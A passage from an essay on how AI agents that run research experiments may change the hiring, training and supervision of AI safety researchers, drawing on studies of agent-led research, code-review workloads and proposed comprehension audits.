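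Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and his co-authors disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran into many of the same problems. More capable models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

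Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the task than from the model. Chen's agents learned from a score whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach.

### How much of Anthropic's research AI leads

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published in September. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and it at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. Claude leads when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. So even the work Claude leads needs people, though the definition doesn't require them to understand what they approve.

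Anthropic's September post put the share at under 1% in February, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence in an earlier report, partly because the sample was small and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The new figures use a different method, but Anthropic is still reporting on itself. They also cover AI research in general, and the tasks that Claude leads may be the easier ones, so a quarter of the tasks could account for much less than a quarter of the progress.

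### If agents run the experiments

Employers may soon have less use for "iterators", people whose main skill is running experiments. Someone involved in MATS's 2025 interviews wrote that AI laboratories still want iterators but admit that automation will largely replace iterators' skills within a few years. The laboratories are now looking for people who can also connect theory to experiment, or at least for iterators with exceptional research taste. This is one person's impression, but it fits the result of Kirgis's experiment.

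Agents lack the judgement to choose a question and recognise a sound answer, which seems to be a reason for the field to select harder. But automation can also make researchers more equal. In the selection model, someone twice as good as a colleague at each of five steps whose effects multiply produced 32 times as much. If agents do two of the steps equally well for both people, the better researcher produces only eight times as much. To stay 32 times as productive, they would have to be 3.2 times as good at each of the other three steps. Ability could still matter more than before if some people can direct a hundred agents usefully and others only five.

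Chen's experiment gives funders another reason not to assume that agents will lack research taste for long. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and in 30 where they chose their own direction. That may be true only of problems with a score, but models may also be getting better at judgement. According to gentic.news, Anthropic reported in June that its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, though choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project.

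A fellowship can change what it measures without raising its standards. A programming test is less useful for judging applicants if agents will do the programming. The fellowship could instead give applicants a flawed paper written by an agent and ask which flaw matters most. In Kirgis's study, the AI reviews included many of the serious flaws but mixed them with minor ones, and the original authors could tell the two apart.

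### If agents produce more than people can check

The opposite inference is that the field will need many more people to check what agents produce. The best evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

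| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Instead of doubling the number of reviewers to restore the old workload, the company mostly let AI do the reviewing, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and his co-authors see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects. The data also come from only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

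AI reviewers don't necessarily save people work. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each, or about a quarter more comments in total, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Some developers would rather remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions at StrongDM, a software company, that forbid human review of code.

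Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield examined evidence closer to AI research, the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

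The growing workload probably carries over to safety research, but the reassuring quality figures may not. Bad code often crashes or annoys a customer, whereas a false result about alignment could mislead people for years. But people don't have to check everything. Chen's agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person about seven years to check at one per working day, but the scores narrowed them down to a handful. Reviewers are needed most for open-ended work, where nobody can rank the results automatically.

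According to The Decoder, Anthropic says human code review has already become its bottleneck. The Decoder also describes the company's scenario of 100 people doing the work of 10,000. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if people have to do no more than 1% of the work themselves. If checking takes 10%, 100 people can do the work of at most 1,000, however fast the agents are, though more reviewers would raise that limit.

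But adding reviewers helps only with errors that a fresh reader might catch. If each of five reviewers independently has an even chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If a fifth of errors look right to everybody, at least 20% will get through however many people check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research by agents may contain such errors, unnoticed by people or other agents, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers from a different background might notice them.

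Reviewers also have to be good. Kirgis and his co-authors describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The authors who graded the agents' work knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer does, and few people could replace them.

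Checking only a sample of research can reduce the number of reviewers needed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose that independent auditors question researchers about some of their AI-assisted work to see whether they understand it. If the researchers don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. The auditors would have to be experts themselves, so this plan needs fewer but more able people. It is good at revealing a widespread problem but could easily miss a single wrong result, even if that result is the most important one.

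### Training people when time may be short

Agents can shorten the time a skill stays useful. In the supervision example, a newcomer who always needed supervision brought a net gain of 3.5 units over five years. If agents take over the newcomer's work after two years, and the newcomer has learned nothing else useful, the net gain is only 0.5 units. The value of training newcomers therefore depends on how long people will still be needed for that particular job, as well as how long research can still make a difference.

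Directing agents also takes time that a senior researcher could spend supervising newcomers. If directing agents doubles what she produces in an hour, supervising a newcomer reduces her output by 2 units a year instead of 1. In the same example, the newcomer's later work would then only offset that reduction, and the first year's loss would remain. The newcomer is worth training only if agents also increase what the newcomer produces, or if the newcomer learns to work without supervision.

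Experienced people also need time to learn the AI tools. At the company that He et al. studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. If one year is left, someone who starts today might reach that level with three months remaining.

Newcomers who rely on agents too early may not learn to judge the agents' work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library with AI understood it less well and, on average, were not significantly faster. If only a year or two remains, Rodriguez's appeal for recruits makes most sense for experienced scientists who can already tell a sound result from a weak one and leave much of the engineering to agents. With more time, a fellowship can still train beginners, but it should have them do some experiments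 by hand before they supervise agents doing the same work.
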